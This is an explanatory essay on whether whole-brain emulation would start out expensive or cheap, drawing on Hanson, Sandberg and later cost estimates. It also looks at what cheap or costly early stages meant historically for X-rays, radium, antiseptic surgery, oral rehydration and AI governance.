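The economist Robin Hanson has written about brain emulation since the 1990s. In 2008 he expected the first emulation to cost far more than its work was worth. He set out this view in an online debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

An emulation that costs more than a human wage has little direct use, but Hanson argued that investors would still fund one. Exclusive rights to a later version that undercut most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. He expected dozens of groups to try once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than $1 billion, and most of them to fail within a decade. A successful group would have included as much biological detail as it could afford, and would then race its rivals to find out how much it could leave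 out.

Hanson guessed that these shortcuts would soon cut the cost by several orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make a working brain model that much more efficient without understanding how it worked. Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably contain far more detail than it needed. If Hanson is right, better software could end the expensive stage quickly, but if Yudkowsky is right, most of the savings have to come from cheaper computers.

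James Miller, another economist, described an even more expensive start in a guest post. He thought many firms and rich individuals would accept a large loss for the prestige of being first. A group with $300 million could rent about $3 billion worth of computers for a thousand off-peak hours, which might be enough to prove its emulation worked. He guessed the emulation would think at a tenth of human speed.

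On those figures, the equivalent of 100 hours of human thought costs $300 million, or $3 million an hour. That is 30,000 times the cost of an engineer who earns $100 an hour. If the cost halved every two years, the expensive stage would last about 30 years. If Hanson's shortcuts also made the emulation a thousand times cheaper straight away, that stage would last about ten years.

Both scenarios assume that computing is still scarce when everything else is ready. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) assumed instead that computers would match the brain's power before anyone could model its small parts well enough. He expected the change to be sudden in that case. By 2011 he thought it relatively unlikely that computing would be cheap by the time the other ingredients were ready.

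### Sandberg's simulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, put numbers on this uncertainty. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random, works out what follows, and repeats this many times. Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios, each with its own values for:

- the level of biological detail an emulation needs, which determines the computing power
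- the budget for computing, between $1 million and $1 billion, with $1–10 million as likely as $100 million–1 billion
- how much computing a dollar will buy in each future year, from a curve that fits past data and eventually flattens
- the year serious work on scanning begins, at some point in the following 30 years
- how long scanning then takes, typically about ten years, by comparison with the Human Genome Project
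- how long the neuroscience takes from the same starting date, with a much wider spread

Emulation arrives once scanning and neuroscience are ready and the budget can buy enough computing, so whichever comes last sets the date. Emulation arrived before 2064 in half of the successful scenarios. Hardware came last in 56% of the successful scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

Sandberg also calculated the overshoot, which is the number of emulations that $1 million can run on the day emulation first works. He chose $1 million because an emulation at roughly that price would start to compete with a human worker. The figure is reasonable for an engineer, who at $100 an hour and 2,000 hours a year would cost $1 million over five years. If the overshoot is above 1, an emulation costs less than this break-even price from the start, so the technology skips the expensive stage.

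When hardware comes last, the overshoot can't exceed 1. The first emulation appears as soon as the project can afford enough computing for one, so it costs the whole budget. $1 million would therefore buy a thousandth of an emulation if the budget were $1 billion, and exactly one if the budget were $1 million, the smallest in the model.

If neuroscience or scanning is the last requirement to be met, computers get cheaper while the project waits. In the earlier example of a $1 billion budget and costs that halve every two years, the first version cost just under $1 million after a 20-year wait, an overshoot of about 1. Every further ten years of waiting multiplies the overshoot by 32.

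In a quarter of Sandberg's scenarios, the overshoot was several billion or more. In a tenth, it was at least 10<sup>16</sup>, or more than a million emulations for every person alive. The largest values came from scenarios in which the brain was unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough came long after computers were powerful enough. Sandberg said it was unclear how plausible these scenarios were.

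The chance of a skip in this model is smaller than the combined 43% for neuroscience and scanning, because some delays are too short to make the first emulation cheap. If the neuroscience is ready one year after a $1 billion project could first afford the hardware, the first emulation still costs about $700 million. If Sandberg's overshoot figures cover all the successful scenarios, at least a quarter of those scenarios were skips. That would put the chance of a skip between 25% and 43%, provided that emulation arrives at all.

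Those figures leave out the cost of electricity. In most scenarios an emulation used much more energy than a real brain, and in some it used more than the world's entire electricity production. An emulation might therefore cost too much to power even if its hardware were cheap.

### How the computing data change the answer

Earlier versions of the paper used computing data that the economist William Nordhaus compiled in 2001. Sandberg later switched to data from Koh and Magee (2006) but kept the older results in an appendix.

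| Result | Koh and Magee data | Nordhaus data |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware last | 56% | 32% |
| Neuroscience last | 35% | 51% |
| Scanning last | 8% | 17% |
| Half of successful scenarios arrive before | 2064 | 2059 |
| Hardware never good enough | 20% | 51% |

A cheap start looks much more likely with the older data, mostly because of which scenarios the percentages include. The "last" figures cover only scenarios in which emulation eventually arrives. With the older data, the curve for computing flattens at a much lower level, so many scenarios that would have had a late, expensive emulation never have one and are left out.

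Across all scenarios, hardware comes last or never arrives in about 65% with the newer data and 67% with the older data. Neuroscience or scanning comes last in about a third with either dataset. An estimate of how cheap emulation would be if it happened should still exclude the scenarios where it never happens, but that estimate then depends heavily on where computing stops getting cheaper.

Hanson objected to this flattening when he reviewed an early version. He accepted that progress in computing could slow, but not that costs would nearly reach a permanent floor by about 2040. In the scenarios where emulation never arrived, artificial computing would stay more expensive than biological brains forever, even though evolution has probably not made brains as efficient as they could be. The fixed range of budgets also seemed to imply that the economy would stop growing.

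In a later version, Sandberg agreed that a floor on the price of computing wasn't obvious, because a rich enough civilisation might be able to afford vast amounts of it. He tried a curve with no floor, in which the price falls by the same percentage every year. This made emulation later and more expensive. Emulation arrived before 2115 in half of the scenarios, hardware was usually the last requirement to be met, and overshoots were generally mild.

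A constant percentage rate of improvement in computing follows the long-run average, which was slower than progress after 2000. With a faster constant rate, hardware would be ready sooner, and neuroscience and scanning would usually be the bottlenecks. So Hanson's objection to the floor may be right, but removing the floor makes a cheap start more likely only if computing also improves fast enough.

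### What has changed since 2014

Sandberg's $1 billion budget limit now looks low, since Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in a single quarter of 2026. With a limit ten times as high, projects could have afforded the hardware six or seven years earlier, assuming its cost halves every two years. Hardware would then less often have been the last requirement to be met.

A bigger budget, however, wouldn't make emulation more likely to skip the expensive stage. Emulation starts out cheap if scanning and neuroscience are finished after the hardware for one emulation falls below $1 million, and the date when hardware reaches that price doesn't depend on how much the richest project can spend. A rich project can only get an emulation earlier, at a higher price. The share of scenarios in which hardware comes last is therefore an imperfect guide to the chance of an expensive start.

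Sandberg's assumption about scanning looks too optimistic. He allowed about ten years for it once serious work began, and set no limit on its cost. Imaging a mouse brain would take 20 of the fastest electron microscopes about four years, and a human brain is 2,400 times larger. Scanning could easily be the last technology needed for emulation to be ready more than 8% of the time.

The case for neuroscience coming last also looks stronger. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, identifies a lack of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models. Longer delays in neuroscience or scanning would give computers more time to get cheaper.

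The range of estimates for the computing required has hardly narrowed since the 2008 roadmap, but we can update the price of computing. The table starts from the 2026 hardware prices in the previous section and assumes that the amount of computing per dollar grows by 50% a year, as it has for AI chips since 2023.

| When everything else is ready | Simple neurons (10<sup>19</sup> calculations per second) | More detail (10<sup>22</sup>) |
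|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $600 million | $300 billion |
| 2036 | $10 million | $5 billion |
| 2046 | $180,000 | $90 million |
| 2056 | $3,000 | $1.6 million |

The price falls below $1 million in about 2042 with simple neurons and in about 2058 with the more detailed model. Schons guesses that the first human emulation might come in the late 2040s, for tens of billions of dollars, but says it could take another 20 to 50 years. An emulation in the late 2040s would skip the expensive stage if simple neurons are enough, but the price would still be far above $1 million if the more detailed model is needed.

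Both dates could be too early because brain models depend heavily on moving data. If the price fell only as fast as memory speeds have improved, by a factor of 1.6 every two years, the simple model would cost $1 million in about 2054 and the detailed one in about 2080.

### Paying for the scan and paying for copies

These hardware prices don't include the scan. Schons puts the first human connectome at around $100 billion, while *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests that perhaps $4 billion would be enough with much faster light microscopes. Existing microscopes of this kind can't resolve enough detail.

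Suppose the scan costs $100 billion in 2046 and each copy needs $180,000 of hardware. If companies run a million copies, each copy's share of the scan is $100,000 and its total cost is $280,000, well below the price of a human engineer's work. If they run only a thousand, each copy's share is $100 million and the investors lose nearly everything. From an employer's point of view, the scan is a development cost, so emulation passes the test either way, but no one would pay for the scan unless they expected the larger market.

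Hanson made a similar point in 1994, using the example of a contract lawyer. He argued that even if uploading is very expensive and few people volunteer, copies of those few could still take over other workers' jobs, though more slowly. Each copy would start with the original's training, and its wages could repay a loan for its computer. Sandberg likewise expected that if scanning came last, a few brains might serve as templates for many emulations.

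A person who wants to be emulated after death needs a scan of their own brain. In the 2046 example, they would pay $180,000 for hardware and billions for the scan. Emulation could therefore skip the expensive stage as a source of labour but remain expensive for decades as a way to survive death.

Scanning could also become cheap while computing remains expensive. People could then have their brains scanned and store the data until somebody can afford to run the emulations.

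### Would cruder versions come first?

In 2011 Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky that brain emulation has a sharp threshold. They thought that a model that is almost right doesn't work at all, while one that is good enough works as well as the original person. Yudkowsky compared this to dialing a phone number, where getting 90% of the digits right still doesn't reach the person. Hanson compared it to an alien radio signal that sounds like noise until somebody works out the code.

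A sharp threshold would remove the period in which people use a poor version, but it wouldn't make the first good version cheap. Hanson said the threshold would lead to a sudden supply of emulations only if computing was already cheap when somebody crossed it, and he doubted that it would be.

Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology* asks whether this fits with Paul Christiano's view that people usually make a bad version of something before a good one. Bad emulations are certainly possible. In 1994 Hanson described "proto-uploads", brain models that get important details wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotions. He expected most of them to go mad or attempt suicide. They would be failed experiments rather than workers, cheap or expensive, so Christiano could be right even if there is no useful middle stage.

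The threshold may be less sharp than it is for a phone number, though. People who have lost large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, so an emulation might work despite some mistakes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* distinguishes how neurons respond from moment to moment, which seems fairly robust, from how their connections change over hours and days. An emulation that got the slower changes wrong might resemble the original person on a long course of a mind-altering drug.

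If researchers left out these slow changes, the emulation might behave normally for only seconds or minutes. It couldn't work as an engineer, but it might still answer a short question, and its owner could then reset it and ask another. At this intermediate stage, emulation would have some use but be worth much less than a human worker.

Sandberg pointed out that a project could also succeed sooner by accepting a slower emulation, because the computing power needed falls in proportion to speed. If the emulation ran at a hundredth of human speed, though, an hour of its thought would take 100 hours and cost the same as at human speed. Slowing it down may also save less than Sandberg assumed, because the computer has to hold the state of every connection in memory at any speed.

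Money might even make up for some of the missing neuroscience. Researchers who don't know which details matter could include everything they can measure, as Hanson expected the first successful project to do. This is the brute-force version in the last-ingredient model, and it would make the first emulation arrive sooner but cost more. It works only if the scan can record the extra details, because a faster computer can't supply a firing threshold that nobody has measured.

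#### Animals

Researchers will almost certainly emulate smaller animals before they emulate people. Some of this work already needs expensive machines, such as the Japanese supercomputer that ran the 2025 simulation of the mouse cortex.

An animal emulation doesn't count as the expensive early stage of human emulation because it can't do the same work. A drug company might pay a great deal for an emulated mouse, but the mouse couldn't do an engineer's job. Human emulation could therefore still be cheap from the start, even if people had spent decades and billions of dollars emulating mice.

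The gap between the first animal emulations and the first human one depends on which ingredient arrives last. If it is hardware, the gap should be long. A human brain has about 1,230 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, so if hardware improves 1.5-fold each year, a project with the same budget would have to wait about 17 years after emulating a mouse to emulate a human. If the last ingredient is knowledge of how neurons work, computers may already be powerful enough for both. The gap would then be only the time needed to scan a human brain and adapt that knowledge to it.

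### Would an emulation cost more than a person?

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) estimates that an hour of work by an emulation would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of work by a skilled person. The author developed the main argument and used the AI model Claude to write most of the technical appendices, which contain the detailed arithmetic.

The estimate starts with a model that splits each neuron into five parts and needs 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> calculations per second. Brain simulation can't use the circuits that make AI chips so fast at AI work, so the arithmetic alone would take about 200,000 chips. The chips would also have to read and update every connection in memory 10,000 times a second, which raises the number to between 400,000 and a million.

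The estimate then assumes better software that updates a connection only when a signal arrives and stores numbers less precisely. This makes the calculations manageable, but the chips must still hold several million gigabytes of data about the connections. The resulting estimate is 10,000 to 40,000 chips, with 20,000 as the central figure.

At $2 an hour per chip, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. An emulation might run at up to five times human speed, so an hour's worth of human thought would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with $200 for an hour of a senior worker's time.

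The software savings are the least certain part of this calculation. Nobody has tested this way of updating connections on tens of thousands of chips at once. Without this method, the emulation would need at least 400,000 chips and cost at least $800,000 an hour, which at human speed is 4,000 times as much as the worker. The central figure also assumes that the emulation can do without many of its weakest connections, which nobody has shown in a realistic brain model. If it needs them all, the cost roughly doubles.

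The cost could also be much lower. The essay cites a separate estimate that about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second would be enough to match the brain's abilities, which is within reach of a single AI chip. Researchers might train a small neural network to imitate an emulation, as AI companies already train small models to imitate large ones. According to the essay, this is plausible for the next few seconds of behaviour, but much less certain for how a person's memories and beliefs develop over years. A network that imitates only the person's behaviour might not count as an emulation.

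The estimate uses today's chip prices, although nobody can build an emulation today. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing each year, an emulation that now costs 40 times the human wage would match it in about 9 years, and one that costs 200 times the wage would match it in about 13. An emulation that arrived in 2050 with these hardware needs would be cheaper than a person from the start, unless memory prices fell much more slowly than computing prices.

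The essay's case for an expensive start is stronger if AI speeds up the research, because computers would then have much less time to get cheaper. Its author expects human-level AI probably within five to ten years, and thinks emulation could follow in roughly a year or more. If computers improve 1.5-fold a year, an emulation would still cost 5 to 26 times as much as a human worker after five years, and 0.7 to 3.5 times as much after ten.

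But if human-level AI comes first, the cost of an emulation should be compared with the cost of AI, not with a human wage. The essay puts the cost of having a current AI model write a 2,000-word memo at a few cents. An emulation would take several hours at $40,000 an hour, so its memo would cost about a million times more. Even after emulations became cheaper than people, employers would have little reason to use one for work that AI could do as well for less.

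Hanson's 1994 scenario avoided this problem by assuming that human-level AI would be too hard to build before emulation. Without that assumption, most of the remaining customers want an emulation of a particular person. AI doesn't lower the break-even price for someone who wants their own mind to continue, but that person also has to pay for their own scan.

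## What changes for society when a capability arrives cheap?

While a technology is expensive, few people own it, so a government can easily find out who they are. If the technology turns out to be harmful, it harms few people before anyone notices. Lawmakers also have time to write rules. Society doesn't automatically get these advantages when a technology is cheap from the start.

Suppose a new garden machine gives one user in ten a lung disease after 15 years. If ordinary households can't afford it for the first 20 years but a hundred rich estates buy one at the start, ten of their gardeners will fall ill in year 15, and doctors will have five years to raise the alarm before ordinary households can buy it. If the machine is cheap from the start and ten million households buy it at once, a million people will fall ill without warning.

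This reasoning assumes that people notice the early harm and act on it. The history of X-rays suggests that they may act very slowly even when they notice the harm quickly.

### X-rays and radium

Röntgen's first paper on X-rays came out on 28 December 1895. According to *Rectification*, a study of an early X-ray picture, a New York newspaper carried the news on 7 January, and a physicist at Yale took what is generally accepted as the first deliberate X-ray in America on 27 January.

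People with no medical training soon began treating patients with X-rays too. *Radiation Evangelists* (2020), a history of early radiation therapy, describes the equipment as expensive but widely available. An operator only had to place the patient near a working tube, and inventors, pharmacists, medical students and entrepreneurs all did so. *The Medical Uses of the X-Rays and Their Employment for These Purposes* (1904), in a British medical journal, complained that tradesmen and electricians were treating disease, and warned about cancer patients in the hands of "the local electrician and gasfitter". Doctors had a financial interest in keeping such rivals out, but untrained operators did put patients in danger.

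The first X-ray injuries appeared within months. Doll (1995), in *Hazards of ionising radiation*, describes an experimenter who gave himself a bald patch by trying to detect a coin through his head. Tufts Now's *X-Ray Vision* (2012) recounts that Herbert Hawks, a recent graduate, demonstrated X-rays for hours at a time at Bloomingdale's in New York in the summer of 1896. *Deleterious Effects of X Rays on the Human Body*, a magazine report from that August, says he had to stop after four days. The skin came off his hands, and he lost the hair at his temples, where he had held his head near the tube to show spectators his jawbone.

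So the public heard about the danger almost at once. By 1898, Stover was complaining in *A Protest against the Fear of Dermatitis* that newspaper stories about burns had frightened people in Denver so badly that surgeons there were struggling to use X-rays. Scientists disagreed about what caused the burns. Doll lists electric charges, ozone and platinum particles among the suspected causes, and says that experiments on rats settled the question only in 1900. The table uses dates from Doll and from Lambert's *Radiation*, a history of radiation protection.

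| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1896 | First reports of burns, sore eyes and hair loss |
| 1899 | John Dennis, a New York journalist, calls for the state to license operators |
| 1900 | Experiments show that the rays themselves cause the damage |
| 1913 | The German Radiological Society publishes the first set of protection rules |
| 1915 | The Röntgen Society in Britain recommends codes of practice, which few people seem to follow |
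| 1928 | An international congress adopts protection standards |
| 1934 | First recommended weekly limit on exposure |
| 1961 | First specific legal regulations on radiation in the UK |

Courts could act sooner by applying ordinary law. *The great Galway x rays case 1904* describes Ireland's first medical negligence trial over X-rays, nine years before the German rules. But without specific laws, some careless uses lasted for decades. Lambert notes that in the 1940s and 1950s nearly every shoe shop had an X-ray machine for fitting children's shoes, though it did little except amuse the children.

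Kemerink, van Engelshoven and colleagues (2015), in *Early X-ray workers*, estimated how many operators died from X-rays. They compared the membership lists of X-ray societies with a German book of honour containing biographies of 404 people killed by radiation work. Someone who began using X-rays in 1896 had roughly a 10–25% chance of eventually dying from them. For people who started between 1900 and 1908, the risk was 1–2%, and by 1935 it was close to zero. The 1896 figure is somewhat speculative, and none of the figures include patients or the beauty parlours that used X-rays to remove hair.

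Most of the fall in risk came before anyone published rules, so operators must have learned to protect themselves. This supports the case for an expensive stage, because if only a few dozen people could have afforded X-rays in the first years, fewer would have worked with them during the most dangerous period. But ten expensive years would not have revealed the full danger. Among workers who died of skin cancer, lasting skin damage appeared on average about 8 years after they started, and death came after about 30.

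Radium is a useful comparison because it was very scarce. Marie and Pierre Curie took until 1902 to purify a tenth of a gram of radium chloride. But a high price per gram limits exposure only if each user needs a lot, and a consumer product needed only a tiny amount of radium. Lambert reports that Americans bought 400,000 bottles of one radium drink between 1925 and 1930, when radiation had already been injuring people for a quarter of a century. Young women who painted watch dials with radium paint pointed their brushes with their lips, and researchers later recorded 55 bone cancers among nearly 3,000 of them.

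### Bostrom's easy nuclear weapon

X-rays mostly hurt the people who used them and their patients. A cheap capability that lets its owner hurt everyone else is a different problem. Nuclear weapons need materials that only a large industrial effort can produce. In a thought experiment in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from common materials.

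In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't tell a ball's colour before drawing it or put it back afterwards.

Suppose one person in ten million would use such a weapon on a city. In a world of 8 billion people, that is 800 attackers, and police who stopped 99% of them would still miss eight. If each weapon cost $1 billion, almost none of the 800 could afford one.

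Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes, there is no reliable way to make countries cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that some would choose mass destruction. He concludes that a general ability to survive such destructive technology would require far stronger preventive policing and global governance. In Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, he and Matthew van der Merwe call the hypothesis an open question, but think it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

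Robin Hanson replied in his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that many people in technology already believe small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, computers and other means. He had not seen a data series showing this trend for any of these harms. He also warned against basing policy on extreme, unlikely cases, as lawyers warn against basing law on them.

Hanson's first point is a good answer to people who say the trend is already visible. It is a weaker answer to the thought experiment itself, because a weapon that was cheap from the start would not show up in any earlier trend. But without a trend, nobody has a good way to estimate how likely such a weapon is, while the surveillance Bostrom describes would have large and certain drawbacks, including the risk that a government abuses it.

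Total surveillance may also be unnecessary in most cases. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests matching the controls to the difficulty of the capability. If the capability requires something rare, governments can monitor the supply of that thing. In the last-ingredient model, this means one scarce ingredient is enough to keep a weapon under control, however cheap the others are. Mass surveillance seems necessary only if the capability requires nothing rare, and even then it would fail if the harm came faster than anyone could respond.

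### Does the cost of AI buy time?

In 2025 Felix Choussat, who writes about AI and national security, argued that the high cost of leading AI models gives governments a temporary chance to control them. Choussat mainly compares AI with cryptography. In 1943 the US Navy paid $50,000 for each of its codebreaking machines, about $1 million in today's money. For decades afterwards, only large institutions had computers powerful enough for serious cryptography, which helped the American government keep the field mostly to itself. Academics published strong encryption methods in the late 1970s. By the 1990s home computers could run them, and the government's control collapsed.

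Choussat expects AI to follow the same path. Better methods make an existing ability cheaper to reproduce, but they also let whoever has the most computers train models with new abilities. The richest companies are therefore likely to discover each dangerous ability first. For a while nobody else can afford to train a model that has it, and governments can use that time to find out how dangerous it is and decide what to restrict.

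The window depends on what the technology costs to develop, not what it costs to use. An AI ability can be cheap to use from the first day, as the hacking test suggested, even if only one company can supply it. That company can monitor how customers use it, refuse some requests and close accounts.

Choussat estimates that a dollar buys three times as much effective training each year. At that rate, a $1 billion training run would cost $1 million after about six years. Sytsma (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND report. As costs fall, more groups find a dangerous capability worth acquiring, until there may be too many for the authorities to police. Export controls and similar measures delay this but probably can't prevent it. Sytsma recommends using the extra time to build defences and to control the other things an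 attacker needs besides AI, because those may stay scarce. The report is theoretical, so it explains why that time would run out but doesn't measure how long it would last.

Evidence from the industry suggests a much shorter window. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), says companies earn back a significant share of a leading model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. By comparison, X-ray users waited 17 years for their first published rules. By Ball's account, a government that uses the window to delay a release also takes away some of the company's most profitable months, giving it a strong reason to resist.

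Theft or publication could end the window overnight. A trained model is a file that fits on a portable drive, and whoever copies it avoids the whole development cost. In 2023 Meta planned to give its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within a week somebody had posted it publicly online. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* treats the deliberate release of models as the strongest objection to light controls, because people can run a released model privately and remove its safety training. *Is the cat out of the bag*, an essay about who could build powerful AI, adds that followers may not need to steal a model, because AI techniques are usually simple once somebody has found them.

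The window therefore seems real but unreliable. It lasts longest for abilities that only the newest and largest models have, and only while the owners keep the model files secure.

Choussat doesn't think governments should always want such control. Cheap cryptography was good for the public because it mainly protects people from attack, and the official monopoly had denied them that protection. An expensive stage is easiest to justify for technologies that help attackers more than defenders.

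### Who benefits from a cheap start?

An expensive stage also does harm, because people who can't pay go without. Sachar and Hirschhorn estimate that oral rehydration saved fifty million lives over about fifty years, an average of a million a year. If each course of treatment had cost thousands of dollars for the first decade, most of the people it saved in that decade would have died. They were largely people who couldn't get an intravenous drip, and they would have been the last to get any other expensive treatment.

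Early X-rays caused injuries, but they also had benefits of this kind. According to *Radiation Evangelists*, army doctors had tested X-ray equipment in Sudan and Afghanistan by 1900. Restricting X-rays for years might have saved some operators' lives, but surgeons would have kept searching blindly for bullets in wounded soldiers.

Waiting looks wise in the garden machine example because the machine has a serious hidden danger and only a trivial benefit, but nobody knows in advance whether a new technology will be like that. If the machine instead cured a disease that killed 100,000 people a year, up to two million people would die for lack of it during a 20-year expensive stage.

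### Cheap methods can spread slowly

Even when a method costs almost nothing, people may take decades to adopt it. Slow adoption gives society some of the time that an expensive stage would have provided, though it also delays the benefits. It offers little protection against something like Bostrom's weapon, which a single early adopter could use to do enormous damage.

Surgeons took up ether quickly, and its use reached Cape Town within six months of the Boston demonstration. They were much slower to adopt antiseptic surgery, although it too used ordinary materials. In 1865 the surgeon Joseph Lister began treating wounds, dressings and instruments with carbolic acid to kill the germs that cause infection, and in 1867 he reported a sharp fall in deaths.

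Ten years after Lister began, his method was well established in Germany but not in Paris or most of England. A surgeon quoted in *Abstracts and Gleanings* visited Paris in 1875 and found that staff at one of its main hospitals had never heard of it. *Early Medical Teaching in Bristol* says that some English hospitals used the method that year, but few used it thoroughly. In 1876 *Chirurgie Antiseptique*, an American review of a French book on antiseptic surgery, said that few American doctors had paid the method much attention. Andrews reports in *The Present State of Opinion on Antiseptic Surgery in the United States* that by 1882 most American surgeons approved of its main principles, though many used their own variations. In *Listerism and Another Step in Advance* (1885), Girard was still complaining about the method's opponents.

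London held out against antiseptic surgery especially long. *Lord Lister* (1918) gives a firsthand account of seven years in the 1870s at one of the city's largest hospitals, where its writer never heard antiseptics mentioned in a surgical lecture. Students had good reason to ignore the method, because their examiners despised it. The book blames the pride of London surgeons, who didn't want to learn from a professor in Scotland. The few who tried the method were often careless, and when their patients died, onlookers concluded that Lister was wrong.

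This account comes from an admirer and may be biased in blaming every failure on the people who copied Lister, but other sources also describe half-hearted copying. *Abstracts and Gleanings* adds that many surgeons rejected the theory behind the treatment. In contrast, *The little-known history of cleanliness and the forgotten pioneers of handwashing* says that Lister's approach "spread swiftly", thanks partly to the hundreds of students he taught. Both descriptions can be right, because the method spread quickly where Lister's students worked and slowly where surgeons had only read about it.

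A common explanation for the contrast with ether is that anyone could see ether work within minutes. With antiseptics, a surgeon had to wait days to see whether an infection developed, and a patient who stayed healthy might have done so without them. Suppose infection kills 40% of patients without antiseptics and 15% with them. A surgeon who tries each method on ten patients has about a 15% chance of seeing no advantage, even if he does everything correctly.

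Ether also made the surgeon's work easier, because the patient lay still. Antiseptics gave him extra steps, and one careless step could spoil the result.

Oral rehydration was slower still to reach everyone who needed it. *Robert K. Crane*, an article about the biochemist behind the discovery, puts deaths from diarrhoea among young children at nearly 5 million in 1982, about 14 years after doctors first used the treatment. The yearly estimate fell to 3 million a decade later and to 2.5 million in a study published in 2003. The number of cases stayed at around a billion between the first two estimates, which suggests that more sick children were surviving. The article credits oral rehydration, though better nutrition and other medical care probably also helped.

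Millions of children were still dying of diarrhoea each year, decades after doctors had a treatment made from salt, sugar and water. *Using Oral Rehydration Therapy (ORT) in the Community* explains that the treatment works best when given where people fall ill, usually at home. Ether spread once surgeons and dentists had learned to use it, but oral rehydration also depends on parents and local healers in many villages, who need to know the recipe and trust it. The drink replaces lost fluid but doesn't stop the diarrhoea, so a parent may think it has failed even while it is keeping the child alive.
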